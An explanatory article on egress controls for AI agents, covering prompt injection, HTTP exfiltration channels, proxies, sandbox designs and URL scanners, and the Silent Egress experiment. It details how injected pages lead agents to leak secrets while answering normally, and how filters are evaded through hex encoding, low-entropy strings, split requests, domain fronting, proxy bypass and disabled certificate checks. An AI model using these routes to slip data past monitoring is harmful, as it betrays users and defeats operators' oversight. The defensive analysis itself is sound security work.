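# Egress filtering and data loss prevention for AI agents: what URL scanning covers and what it misses

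## How can data leave through an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web fetcher, a shell or an email client. The model only produces text. Software around it detects text in an agreed format (a tool call), runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to produce its next text. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) traces this loop through OpenAI's Assistants API, Claude's computer-use features and open frameworks such as LangChain. An agent that answers a customer's mail or repairs software usually needs both access to private data and a way to reach other machines, and this combination makes it risky.

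An agent's egress is the traffic that leaves the environment it runs in. Exfiltration is the transfer, deliberate or accidental, of private data to a party not entitled to it. A password that an agent pastes into a public bug report by mistake counts as much as one that a thief extracts. Few useful agents can work without egress, so whoever runs one has to know which parts of an outgoing request can hold data and which of those parts the security controls inspect.

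### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The best-known way to make an agent act against its user is prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter whose system asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV, and the model treats this data as an instruction. Security specialists call this indirect injection because the attacker doesn't interact with the system directly. In direct injection, the attacker types into the chat field. Lan and colleagues describe a type of indirect injection that they call implicit. Many assistants automatically preview any link in a conversation, so the page's title and metadata reach the model even though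 the user neither asked for them nor sees them.

Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text separately, so the database never executes the text. A language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the fetched page as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. Training and special markers around untrusted text can make an attack less likely to work, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and he warns against products whose makers claim to "stop" it.

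He prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records. No component malfunctioned. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file.

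Like the compiler, an agent under prompt injection has permissions that the attacker lacks. It can use the user's credentials to read their mailbox and fetch web pages. When it copies a line from the mailbox into a web request, it uses valid permissions and a tool that works as designed, so the request passes access checks. Lan and colleagues point out that the deputy in classic cases is confused about whom it is serving, whereas an agent is confused about what its user meant, because the request to fetch a page and the commands inside that page are in the same input.

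That difference affects the remedy. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler holds a separate one for its statistics file, so it cannot apply its own authority to the user's file by mistake. This works because a compiler can reliably distinguish the two tokens. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and calls for deterministic safeguards outside the model, which limit what the system can do whatever text the model produces. Egress controls can be such safeguards. They act on the third of three conditions that Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a route by which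 data can get out.

### One request, from lookup to redirect

Suppose an agent posts a comment to a support system over HTTPS, which is HTTP, the web's request protocol, inside the encryption protocol TLS. Without the encryption, the request might look like this:

```
POST /tickets/4821/comments?lang=en HTTP/1.1
Host: support.example.com
User-Agent: fetch-tool/2.1
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 31

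{"text": "Printer works again"}
```

Data can leave at almost every stage of an HTTPS request. *HTTP Semantics* (2022), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, describes the usual order. The client resolves the host name to a network address, connects to that address, secures the connection with TLS, and only then sends the request.

The client first makes a DNS lookup, asking a resolver, the DNS server that turns host names into network addresses, for the address of support.example.com. A host name can contain data, and the owner of a domain can run the name server that answers for every name beneath it. A lookup can therefore deliver data to that owner before any web connection exists. The connection that follows exposes only an address, a port and a time, although the choice and timing of connections can in principle serve as a covert channel, a means of passing information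 through something not meant to carry it.

The client and server then agree on encryption keys in the TLS handshake. The client's opening message normally includes the server's name in plaintext, where a device on the path can read it. The IETF's *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a standard published in March 2026, lets the client encrypt that name. An observer may still infer the destination from an unencrypted DNS query or from the server's address. Everything sent after the handshake is encrypted, including every line of the request above.

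An HTTP request starts with its method. GET requests a resource and POST submits content for processing. There are eight standard methods, so the choice of method can convey at most three bits per request. A more practical problem is that the word "safe", which the IETF applies to GET and three other methods, can be misleading. It means only that the client isn't asking for a change on the server. But most servers record every request in an access log, whatever its method, so an agent with "read-only" web access can still send data to anyone who reads that log.

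In an HTTP request, the path (`/tickets/4821/comments`) and the query string (`lang=en`) follow the method. The receiving server alone decides what they mean, and it can log a path even if no page exists there. The IETF recommends that software support addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, which is enough for 160 keys of 50 characters each. It also advises against putting sensitive information in an address, because servers, proxies and browsers log and display addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the danger is greater for agents because an image load or link preview can send such an address in the background. The client does not transmit the fragment, the part after a "#", so network controls cannot inspect it, but scripts on the loaded page can read it.

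Headers are the name-and-value lines after the request's first line. HTTP sets no limit on their length, and a proxy must forward headers it does not recognise unless its operator has configured it otherwise, so an invented header passes by default. Among the standard headers, cookies and authorisation headers hold credentials, and the Referer header can include the address of the page that led to the request, along with any private data in that address. The body comes last and has the most room. It can hold form entries, messages and whole files, up to the size the server accepts.

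For an agent, the server's response matters as much as the request, because the returned text joins the model's input and may contain the injection that shapes the next request. The response may also be a redirect, a status code with another address, which the client may follow automatically. The client then repeats the whole sequence, including the lookup, for a destination that the first server chose, and a check on the first address alone misses it. If the client automatically follows a redirect with status code 307, it has to keep the original method, so it sends a POST a second time with its body. The IETF tells developers to consider removing cookies and authorisation headers before their software follows a redirect.

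Some requests come from machines or programs other than the agent. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. A malicious email could lead the assistant to put private data in the address of a link or an image in its answer, and the user's browser would have made the request when it loaded the image. A provider's machine may also fetch a page on the agent's behalf (a server-side fetch). An MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, may have its own network access.

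### Attack, compromise and mistake

A leak can start with an outside attacker, a compromised model or tool, or the agent's own mistake. The request may look the same in all three cases, but the chance of stopping it differs.

Lan and colleagues assume an outside attacker who controls little beyond public web pages and redirects. The attacker doesn't need to know the system prompt or the model's parameters, and cannot change the agent's code, read the user's encrypted traffic or insert messages into the chat. Every step of the attack has to use a tool the agent already has, so operators can limit the attack by restricting those tools. However, the attacker can keep trying with different wording or another encoding. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, and suggests that operators watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack.

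A malicious tool, or malware running alongside the agent, can send data out without manipulating the model. Willison made this distinction in a correction of 30 August 2026 to his account of an attack on a Claude agent. Malware had started on the machine, but a reader pointed out that the model never followed instructions from the malicious website, and Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection. Malicious code can ignore the agent's web tool and proxy settings and open connections directly, so only a control that the surrounding system imposes on all traffic can restrict it.

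An agent can leak data by mistake, with no attacker involved. For example, it may search the web for an error message that contains an access token, or attach the wrong file to a ticket. Nobody is trying to disguise the data, so it tends to travel in plain form, which simple pattern matching has the best chance of catching. But the destination is often a reputable site that any list of permitted domains would include.

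An investigator who has only the outgoing request may be unable to tell these cases apart. It helps to follow David C's suggestion to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, tool use and API calls.

### Which control can inspect which channel

A forward proxy is a server that relays clients' outgoing requests and can log, inspect or block them. For HTTPS, it often relays an encrypted connection called a CONNECT tunnel, which exposes only the host name and port to the proxy. To inspect the rest, the proxy must perform TLS interception, which means decrypting the traffic and re-encrypting it with a certificate that the operator has set the client to trust.

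Data loss prevention (DLP) inspects outgoing content for data known or suspected to be sensitive. It can only inspect content it can read, so for HTTPS it runs after TLS interception or inside the tool that makes the request.

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations; the proxy or firewall blocks everything else. Most allowlists for web traffic specify domains and don't restrict what a request contains.

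URL-level scanning checks only the address of a request, which consists of the host, path and query string. A scanner might look for a string that matches the known format of a key or seems too random to be a word.

The table adds DNS control, which is logging or filtering at the resolver. "Content" means that the control can read the data in that channel, but may not recognise a secret in it. "Destination" means that the control can identify where the traffic is going but does not read the data. "No" means that the traffic never reaches the control. All five controls sit on the agent's own egress, and the allowlist works at the proxy. The columns for URL-level scanning and DLP assume decrypted requests.

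| Channel | Forward proxy (CONNECT tunnel only) | Domain allowlist | URL-level scanning | DLP on the full request | DNS control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query string | destination | destination | content | content | destination |
| Path | destination | destination | content | content | destination |
| Header | destination | destination | destination | content | destination |
| Body | destination | destination | destination | content | destination |
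| Upload to a permitted service | destination | destination | destination | content | destination |
| Name in a direct DNS lookup | no | no | no | no | content |
| Image loaded by the user's browser | no | no | no | no | no |
| Fetch by a provider's server | no | no | no | no | no |
| Onward request by a remote tool server | no | no | no | no | no |

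## What does a forward proxy see of an agent's traffic?

A forward proxy can inspect only the traffic that reaches it, and most programs use one only if somebody has configured them to. The usual way is to set environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY` to the proxy's address. Many common tools read these variables, but they don't have to, and a program that ignores them connects straight to its destination. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, the engineer simedw demonstrates this with a few lines of Python that post data to an outside server while the variables are set. A program can also bypass the proxy by accident if its developer never added proxy support.

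### Closing the other routes

To force an agent's traffic through a proxy, an operator has to close every other route out of the network. simedw's description of the production sandboxes at the company V7 starts with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. The agent's container joins an internal network that has no default route to the outside. The proxy joins that network and a second one with internet access.

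Direct connections now fail, but the agent can still send data out through DNS lookups because Docker provides a resolver on the internal network. The agent can also contact any other port that the proxy's container exposes, and it may reach services on the host machine through the network's gateway address. IPv6 traffic bypasses firewall rules that cover only IPv4.

The final version therefore adds a host firewall that accepts new connections from the agent's network only to the proxy's address and port. It drops UDP, which carries most DNS queries, and ICMP, which ping uses and which can also carry hidden data. simedw turns IPv6 off and blocks traffic aimed at the host. The environment variables remain only so that ordinary tools can find the proxy. This setup assumes that the agent has no permission to change the host's firewall.

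The location of the firewall matters too. In INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, a developer runs the proxy on a Mac but puts the firewall rules inside the virtual machine where the agent works. The rules hold only while the agent lacks administrator rights there. The rules also disappeared on reboot, so the developer wrote a service to reload them. If that service fails, the command prompt flashes a warning but the network stays open. Cutting off the network instead locked the developer out of the virtual machine, because the tool that manages it needs the same network. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running coding agents, gives the agent administrator rights inside its virtual machine. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the proxy that enforces network policy runs on the host, where those rights don't apply.

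A proxy without a firewall around it can still catch mistakes. Apache Magpie's *egress-gateway* is a small proxy that an agent framework's tools find through environment variables. It blocks requests to any host that isn't on its list, but it can't block traffic from a program that never connects to it.

### What each kind of proxy can read

With a CONNECT tunnel, the client first sends the proxy a plaintext request containing a host name and port. The proxy checks the host against its rules, looks up the address, connects, and then copies bytes in both directions. The client and the destination perform the TLS handshake through the tunnel, so the proxy never holds the encryption keys. INNOQ's developer uses the open-source proxy Squid this way, with an allowlist of 12 entries.

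A server-name filter, a firewall that reads the plaintext name in the TLS handshake, obtains much the same information without the client's cooperation. AWS's 2026 post *Control which domains your AI agents can access* points out that the firewall must be set to let the TCP connection open first, because the name arrives only afterwards. A blocked server therefore still receives a connection attempt, but no request. Magpie's proxy, by contrast, refuses a host before opening any connection to it.

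A proxy can read an entire plain HTTP request because it isn't encrypted. TLS interception gives the proxy the same view of HTTPS. In microsandbox, an open-source sandbox, the documentation says that the sandbox software loads a certificate authority, a key it uses to sign certificates, and adds it to the list of authorities that programs in the sandbox trust. When a program opens an HTTPS connection, the proxy intercepts the handshake and generates a certificate for the requested site. The program accepts the certificate, and the proxy can then apply its rules to the request before forwarding it to the real server.

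The entries below show the most that each kind of proxy could log about the support comment from the earlier example, in a simplified format that isn't specific to any product. The plain HTTP entry is for the case where the agent used no encryption.

```
CONNECT tunnel
  10:15:23  CONNECT support.example.com:443

Server-name filter
  10:15:23  203.0.113.20:443  server name: support.example.com

Plain HTTP
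  10:15:23  POST http://support.example.com/tickets/4821/comments?lang=en
            User-Agent: fetch-tool/2.1
            Content-Type: application/json
            {"text": "Printer works again"}

TLS interception
  10:15:23  POST https://support.example.com/tickets/4821/comments?lang=en
            User-Agent: fetch-tool/2.1
            Content-Type: application/json
            {"text": "Printer works again"}
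```

If the agent had put a customer's password in the comment or the query string, the first two entries would look the same. Without decryption, a URL scanner at the proxy can check only the host name of an HTTPS address. A rule that searches query strings for the format of an access key will therefore never match an HTTPS request. It won't produce an error either, so an operator may take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing leaked. The operator could instead scan addresses inside the agent's web tool, before encryption, but that scan would miss a shell command that makes its own request.

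A log may also contain less than the proxy can read. The standard listing in Docker's *Monitoring policies* has one line per host, with the matching rule and a request count, but no path, even for connections that the proxy decrypts. An investigator could learn that a sandbox contacted a model provider 42 times, but not what it sent. Logging complete addresses and bodies is risky, however, because the log then stores every secret that passes through the proxy.

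### What interception costs

Interception also lets the operator keep credentials out of the sandbox. simedw gives the agent placeholder keys, and the proxy substitutes the real ones after the request leaves the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced a similar arrangement together with TLS interception. The agent can't leak real keys it doesn't have, but it can still misuse the account by sending requests through the proxy.

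Setting up the certificates takes some work because programming languages keep their trusted certificates in different places, and simedw sets five environment variables to cover them. A program that the operator overlooks fails with a TLS error. Turning off certificate checks is a tempting fix, and simedw warns that agents are very good at finding such fixes. The sandbox may still contain the agent, but the agent can leave the checks off in code that later runs elsewhere, with no protection against an impostor server. INNOQ's developer decided against interception because of the certificates.

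Some programs accept only a particular certificate or key for their service, a practice called certificate pinning. They may reject the proxy's certificate even on a correctly configured machine. The operator then has to do without the program or exempt its hosts from interception, which returns their traffic to a CONNECT tunnel. Broader exemptions hide more traffic from the proxy. Docker's *Network policies*, which documented an earlier version of Docker Sandboxes in March 2026, warns that exempting all of github.com prevents the proxy from seeing what the agent accesses there.

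An intercepting proxy holds the plaintext of every request it decrypts, and often the real credentials. An attacker who breaks into it can read the traffic of all the agents behind it. The key of its certificate authority is just as sensitive, because anyone who steals it could impersonate any website to clients that trust that authority. By default, microsandbox reuses one authority for all the sandboxes on a machine. simedw runs many sandboxes through a single proxy process. Both choices save effort but increase the damage from a single break-in.

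Even after decrypting traffic, a proxy can inspect it only if it can parse the protocol. WebSocket, a protocol for two-way messages between a client and a server, begins with an HTTP request and then switches to its own message format, so a proxy that parses only HTTP can check the opening request but not the messages after it. SSH, which developers use for remote logins and transferring code, has its own encryption and no HTTP path to check. HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs over UDP, so a proxy that handles only TCP never receives it. Blocking UDP normally makes browsers fall back to an older version that the proxy can handle.

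Operators can also intercept traffic to only some destinations. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes a sandbox whose proxy checks both the destination and the program making the connection. If the operator marks a destination with the setting `protocol: rest`, the proxy decrypts its traffic and checks the method and path of each request. Without this setting, the proxy relays the connection without inspecting its content. Two entries for the same host can therefore look almost identical in a policy file but provide very different protection.

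### When the visible name is not the destination

Filtering by host name works only if the client connects to the site it names. This can fail on large hosting networks, where many sites share the same servers. In domain fronting, the client gives a permitted name in the visible part of the connection and a different one in the encrypted Host header. If the hosting network routes by that header, the request reaches the second site. Google and Amazon stopped supporting the technique in 2018, but a defender can't assume that every host has.

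Docker's documentation described this weakness in March 2026 as inherent to HTTPS proxying, yet it also says that operators lose domain fronting detection when they exempt a host from interception. A proxy can compare the two names only if it decrypts the request instead of just relaying the tunnel.

Server-name filters have a simpler weakness. The filter checks only the name, while the client chooses the address, so a client can give a permitted name and connect to a different server. A CONNECT proxy normally looks up the permitted name itself and connects to the address it finds, so a false name helps an attacker only if the permitted server will pass the request on. AWS acknowledges that its firewall checks the names in TLS and HTTP headers, not the IP address, and that traffic with manipulated headers could bypass it. AWS suggests adding rules for IP addresses or filtering DNS. DNS filtering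 can stop a client from looking up a blocked site, but not from connecting to an address it already has.

The owner of a domain decides which address it points to, so even a genuine name can point to a private address inside the operator's own network, such as the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. simedw's proxy does all DNS lookups itself and refuses any address that isn't publicly reachable. It then connects to the address it checked, so a later DNS change cannot redirect the connection.

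Encrypted Client Hello, the new standard for hiding the server's name, affects server-name filters most. The client gets a public key for the site, usually through DNS, and uses it to encrypt its real opening message inside an outer one. This works only for sites that publish a key. The outer message contains a public name, which may belong to the hosting company and be the same for all the sites it serves. In that case, a filter that reads only the outer name must allow or block all those sites together. Firefox and Chrome have supported Encrypted Client Hello since 2023, so an agent that drives a browser may use it even if nobody planned for it.

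A CONNECT proxy still receives a host name, because it needs one to open the tunnel, but it can no longer compare that name with the one in the handshake. An intercepting proxy can't decrypt the inner message because it doesn't have the site's private key. The standard allows it to answer under the public name with a certificate the client trusts, and the client can then retry without that encryption. simedw's sandbox largely avoids the problem because it has no DNS from which a client could fetch the site's public key.

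### Docker Sandboxes

Docker has changed both the default and the reach of its proxy since March 2026. In the earlier version, a new sandbox could contact anything except private and local addresses. That protected the operator's internal network but did little to prevent exfiltration, because an agent could still send data to any public website. The mode names were also misleading, since "allowlist mode" permitted everything the user hadn't blocked and "denylist mode" blocked everything the user hadn't allowed.

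Docker has since deprecated those commands in favour of a separate tool, `sbx`. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, a sandbox now blocks all outgoing TCP connections unless a rule allows the destination. UDP is off unless the user turns on an experimental feature, and ICMP stays blocked. The user chooses how strict the rules are before the first run. Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets: Open allows all traffic, Balanced allows a list of common development services, and Locked Down blocks even the model provider until the user adds it. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* suggests starting with Balanced.

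The earlier proxy decrypted HTTPS by default and let users exempt hosts. The current one is more selective. An unofficial mirror of Docker's *Troubleshooting* explains which connections it decrypts, and Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes*, written by another vendor, likewise reports that Docker decrypts traffic to hosts for which it injects credentials. The log shows how each connection left the sandbox:

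| Log entry | Traffic | Does the proxy decrypt TLS? | Does it inject credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forward` | HTTP or HTTPS from a client that uses the proxy settings | yes | yes |
| `forward-bypass` | HTTP or HTTPS from a client that uses the proxy settings | no | no |
| `transparent` | Connections from a client that doesn't use the proxy settings | no | no |
| `network` | Other protocols, such as SSH | no | no |

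Docker checks the destination in every row. A program that ignores the environment variables goes through the transparent route, where the same host rules apply. But if it sends a password in the path of an HTTPS request to a permitted host, the proxy cannot read the password.

Users can control requests more closely with HTTP rules. Docker's *Policy concepts* explains how these combine with ordinary network rules. If a network rule allows a host, requests to it may use any method and path that an HTTP rule doesn't deny. If only an HTTP rule allows the host, the proxy blocks every request that doesn't match the rule. So a user who wants an agent to read from a service without writing to it has to remove the network rule that allows the host, because otherwise an HTTP rule that allows only reads has no effect. When a decision depends on the method or path, Docker blocks any connection that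 the proxy can't inspect, including those on the transparent route, so programs that rely on such connections stop working.

Docker's *Organization network access policies* describes rules that can also check query strings, and a "Read-only" option that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. Read-only access still lets an agent send data out in the URL. A path pattern such as `/repos/*` accepts any text after the slash. A query string rule lists the entries a request must include, but Docker doesn't say that additional ones are blocked. According to Docker, rules in its own cloud sandboxes match only destinations, so these checks aren't available there.

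Docker acknowledges further limits. The default list includes wildcards such as `*.googleapis.com`, which cover many services besides the AI ones. MCP servers that a user registers locally run on the host, outside the sandbox and its network rules.

### AWS's filter for AgentCore Browser

AgentCore Browser is a hosted browser that agents can operate. AWS shows customers how to place it on a private network with no direct internet access and route its traffic through AWS Network Firewall, which reads the server name and drops connections to any domain that isn't on an allowlist. As in Docker's design, the agent can't opt out, because it doesn't control the routing. Docker's forward proxy handles traffic from clients configured to use it, and its transparent proxy handles the rest. Amazon's firewall requires no proxy settings, so the same arrangement also covers AgentCore's tool for running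 code.

A mistake in the routing can undo this. AWS warns that when a company sends traffic from several private networks through one central firewall, the firewall's domain rules apply by default only to traffic from the network in which it runs. Traffic from the other networks can bypass the rules until an administrator adds their address ranges. The browser would still work normally, so the easiest way to notice the problem is to request a domain that should be blocked, a test AWS includes in its instructions.

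In its basic form, the firewall can't read the path, headers or body of an HTTPS request. To inspect them, the customer has to turn on TLS inspection and write rules for Suricata, an open-source engine that searches network traffic for patterns. The browser must also trust the firewall's certificate authority. AWS's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026) announced support in AgentCore Browser for custom root certificates and for the policies that companies use to manage Chrome on employees' computers. Those policies restrict navigation and downloads inside the browser, before encryption, so they work without TLS inspection. They don't apply to programs that connect without the browser, so the firewall is still necessary.

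## What can a scanner learn from the URL alone?

A URL scanner running inside the agent's web tool, or at a proxy that decrypts traffic, can read a request's full URL and must decide from that alone whether to allow the request. Pipelock, an open-source egress proxy for AI agents, runs 11 checks on each URL, including a domain blocklist, credential patterns, randomness tests and a length limit.

The scanner usually has no copy of the user's private data to compare with the URL, so it looks for patterns common in secrets and hostile URLs. Ordinary URLs sometimes match these patterns too, and an attacker can often put the data into a form that avoids them.

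The scanner also has to decode the URL before checking it for patterns. A URL can represent any character as a percent sign followed by a code, so `%41` means A. A pattern for a key may miss one encoded this way, and the decoded text may contain another layer of codes.

### Blocked hosts and domain endings

The simplest check compares the URL's host with a blocklist. Oktsec's *Egress DLP*, the documentation for another agent proxy, gives an example list of five paste and file-drop sites, including pastebin.com and transfer.sh. Anyone can leave text or files on these sites for someone else to collect, and few agents need them for their work. The list blocks requests to those sites but not to a domain that an attacker has just registered.

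The operator may not know what is on the list. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), Anthropic's coding agent sends the host name to a service at Anthropic, which replies whether the agent may fetch from it. The rules behind the reply are opaque. Exceptions can also override a block. In Pipelock's less strict modes, domains on the API allowlist are exempt from the blocklist, so a broad wildcard there may unblock more than the operator intended.

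Some filters block whole top-level domains, the last part of a host name. One filter that Lan and colleagues tested in *Silent Egress* blocks eight of them because of their reputation for abuse. Six are country codes, including .ml for Mali and .ga for Gabon, so the filter would block every website under those domains. It would also block abc.xyz, the website of Google's parent company. An attacker can avoid the rule by paying for a .com or .net address.

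Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that a domain spelled with a Cyrillic "а" can look identical to amazon.com but be a different domain. A program that compares the characters exactly will tell the two apart, but an administrator reading a list of domains may not. Programs also differ in how they convert look-alike characters to a standard form, so the filter and the client may interpret the same address as different hosts. Anthropic recommends using ASCII-only domain names where possible.

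### Keywords and credential patterns

A keyword filter searches the URL for words that tend to accompany secrets. The one in *Silent Egress* blocks any URL that contains "api_key", "secret", "password", "token", "auth" or a few similar strings. It catches a secret sent with such a label, as might happen if an agent accidentally pastes a line from a configuration file into a search. A key sent alone under a harmless parameter name gets past the filter.

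A filter that matches keywords anywhere in the URL will predictably block some harmless pages. Matching "auth" blocks a news site's author pages, and matching "secret" blocks any address containing "secretary". A help page about resetting a password is also likely to have "password" in its path.

Credential patterns are more precise. Each describes the format of one kind of key by its prefix, length and permitted characters. Pipelock has 48 built-in patterns, which cover API keys, cryptocurrency keys and financial identifiers. For financial identifiers, it also verifies a checksum. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, is calculated from the others, so the checksum rejects about nine in ten random numbers of the right length.

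Patterns work best for keys whose issuer gave them a distinctive format. The 20-character identifier in an AWS access key is easy to match because it starts with a fixed prefix such as AKIA, but the 40-character secret that goes with it has no prefix and resembles any other random string of that length. HashiCorp's *Why default secret detection rules don't work (and how to fix it)* points out that default patterns also miss formats that companies invent for themselves. HashiCorp sells a scanner that accepts custom patterns, but the point holds for any such tool. Credential patterns also won't match sensitive prose, such as a sentence from a medical record.

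A pattern can also match by chance inside a long encoded string. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* describes two common remedies. The scanner can require a related keyword nearby, or require that no other letter or digit be directly next to the key. Both reduce false alarms, but Semgrep acknowledges that fewer false alarms often come with more missed secrets.

Much of the experience with secret scanning comes from source code, where the scanner can read the whole file. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes adding contextual reasoning to the step that verifies a suspected secret. A URL provides much less context, perhaps only a parameter name such as `data`. Even a correct match may not be a leak, because some web services take an API key in the URL. Google's static map images work this way, so a scanner that blocks every key it recognises will break them.

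### Length limits

A length limit restricts how much data one URL can hold, whatever form the data takes. Pipelock's sample configuration sets the limit at 2,048 characters, and Anthropic's web fetch tool for developers rejects URLs longer than 250 characters.

These limits stop an agent from sending a whole document in one URL, but a password still fits, and 250 characters can hold four 50-character keys. An agent can also send more data by making repeated requests. Pipelock's sample configuration permits 60 requests a minute, so an agent that filled every URL could send a domain about 120,000 characters a minute. The proxy can limit data per minute for each domain, but the sample configuration leaves that limit off.

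Strict length limits also block some legitimate links. Links with tracking parameters can exceed 250 characters, and so can signed links, which include a cryptographic signature in the query string to give temporary access to a private file. Anthropic combines its limit with a rule that the model may fetch only URLs that have already appeared in the conversation, but still warns that some risk remains when an agent handles sensitive data alongside untrusted content.

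### Entropy thresholds

Random keys use their characters more evenly than most words do. Shannon entropy measures this evenness in bits per character:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is one character's share of the string, and the sum runs over all the different characters. The example key in *Silent Egress*, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, has 20 characters. The letter E and the underscore each occur three times, so p is 0.15 for both. The other 14 characters occur once each, so p is 0.05.

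```
14 characters that occur once:        14 × 0.05 × log2(1/0.05) = 3.03
 2 characters that occur three times:  2 × 0.15 × log2(1/0.15) = 0.82

H = 3.85 bits per character
```

Lan and colleagues set their entropy filter to block parameter values longer than 10 characters with an entropy above 4.0, so it would not block their own example key.

A value of 16 characters or fewer can't exceed this threshold, so the filter can't block it, and the filter's stated minimum length of 10 makes no difference. Entropy is highest when no character repeats. In a string of n characters, each then has a share of 1/n, and the formula gives log₂ n, which is exactly 4.0 for 16 characters.

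The size of the alphabet limits entropy too. Hexadecimal text uses 16 symbols, the digits and the letters a to f, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ 16, which is also 4.0. (Mixing capital and small letters would add symbols, but programs rarely do that.) A secret key or any other data converted to hexadecimal will therefore pass the filter, however long it is.

A scanner with a higher threshold misses more. Pipelock's sample configuration uses 4.5, as does a scanner whose source code appears on Docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language. According to a comment in that code, real API keys have 4.5 to 5.5 bits per character and hexadecimal hashes have 3.5 to 4.0. But a string needs at least 23 characters to exceed 4.5. A random key of 32 letters and digits averages just over 4.5, so a scanner with this threshold would miss many keys of that length.

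The same comment puts English text at 1.5 to 2.0 bits. That is closer to estimates that allow for how predictable each letter is from the ones before it. The formula above ignores the order of the letters and gives about 4 bits for a long English phrase. An ordinary search query can therefore score higher than a key:

| String | Bits per character | Above 4.0? |
|---|---|---|
| `Printer works again` | 3.58 | no |
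| `SECRET_API_KEY_12345` | 3.85 | no |
| `best way to clean a coffee grinder without removing the burrs` | 4.06 | yes |
| Any string of decimal digits | at most 3.32 | no |
| Any hexadecimal string in one letter case | at most 4.00 | no |
| Random key of 32 letters and digits | about 4.5 on average | nearly always |

Signed links also cause false alarms. The filter usually blocks a link whose signature is in base64, an encoding that uses 64 symbols, but lets it through if the signature is in hexadecimal. The result depends on which encoding the storage service uses, not on whether the link is harmful. Session identifiers, tracking codes and the random names of shared documents cause the same problem.

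Some tools use a separate threshold for each alphabet. CERN's *detect-secrets 1.5.0*, a page about an open-source secret scanner, lists one limit for base64 strings and another for hexadecimal ones. A lower hexadecimal limit would catch more keys, but it would also cause frequent false alarms for a coding agent, because code-hosting sites identify each saved version of a project by a hexadecimal hash in its URL. Biome, a source code checker, uses an adjusted entropy score with a default threshold of 4.1. Its documentation advises users to raise the threshold for fewer false alarms and lower it to catch more secrets.

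Security Boulevard's *How to reduce false positives while scanning for secrets* (2021) illustrates how bad the trade-off can get with a test on source code. One popular scanner reported 210,421 secrets based on entropy. The testers examined the first 50, and all were false positives. The scanner also missed several real secrets whose entropy was below its threshold. URLs differ from source code, and tools have improved since 2021, but the formula for entropy is the same.

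### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (February 2026) tested some of these checks on a working agent. Lan and colleagues at eBay built the agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight language model, and ran everything on their own machines. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions to send a secret to a server the researchers controlled. That server recorded the requests it received, so the results don't depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

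The researchers put the instructions in the page's title, metadata, body or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through a chain of up to three redirects. The instructions told it to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

Requests reached the researchers' server in 423 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of these, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the leak, so a filter that checked only the answer would have missed it. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server, which is evidence that the hidden instructions caused the requests. The controls don't measure how often a scanner would block legitimate traffic, because the agent had no reason to contact that server without the instructions.

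The 88.1% figure is hard to apply to agents in real use. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple instructions and a more inventive attacker would do better. But they also say the setup favoured the attacker, since the secret was already in the model's input and the system prompt had no security advice. They argue that stronger models might be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions more reliably, but they tested only one model. The result does show that an agent can leak a secret through its web tool while giving its user a normal answer.

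For the defence tests, the researchers used the version of the attack with instructions in the page body, no redirects and the secret in one piece. They ran each defence 30 times. An attempt in this table is a run in which the agent tried to send a request to the attacker's server:

| Defence | Runs with an attempt | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Security warning in the system prompt | 20 | 20 |
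| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Both prompt defences | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 25 | 0 |
| Keyword filter | 7 | 0 |
| Entropy filter | 0 | 0 |
| All defences together | 0 | 0 |

Even with both prompt defences in place, the attack succeeded against this model in more than half of the runs. Lan and colleagues conclude that network controls are far more effective. They may well be right, but the lower half of the table is weaker evidence for this than its row of zeros suggests.

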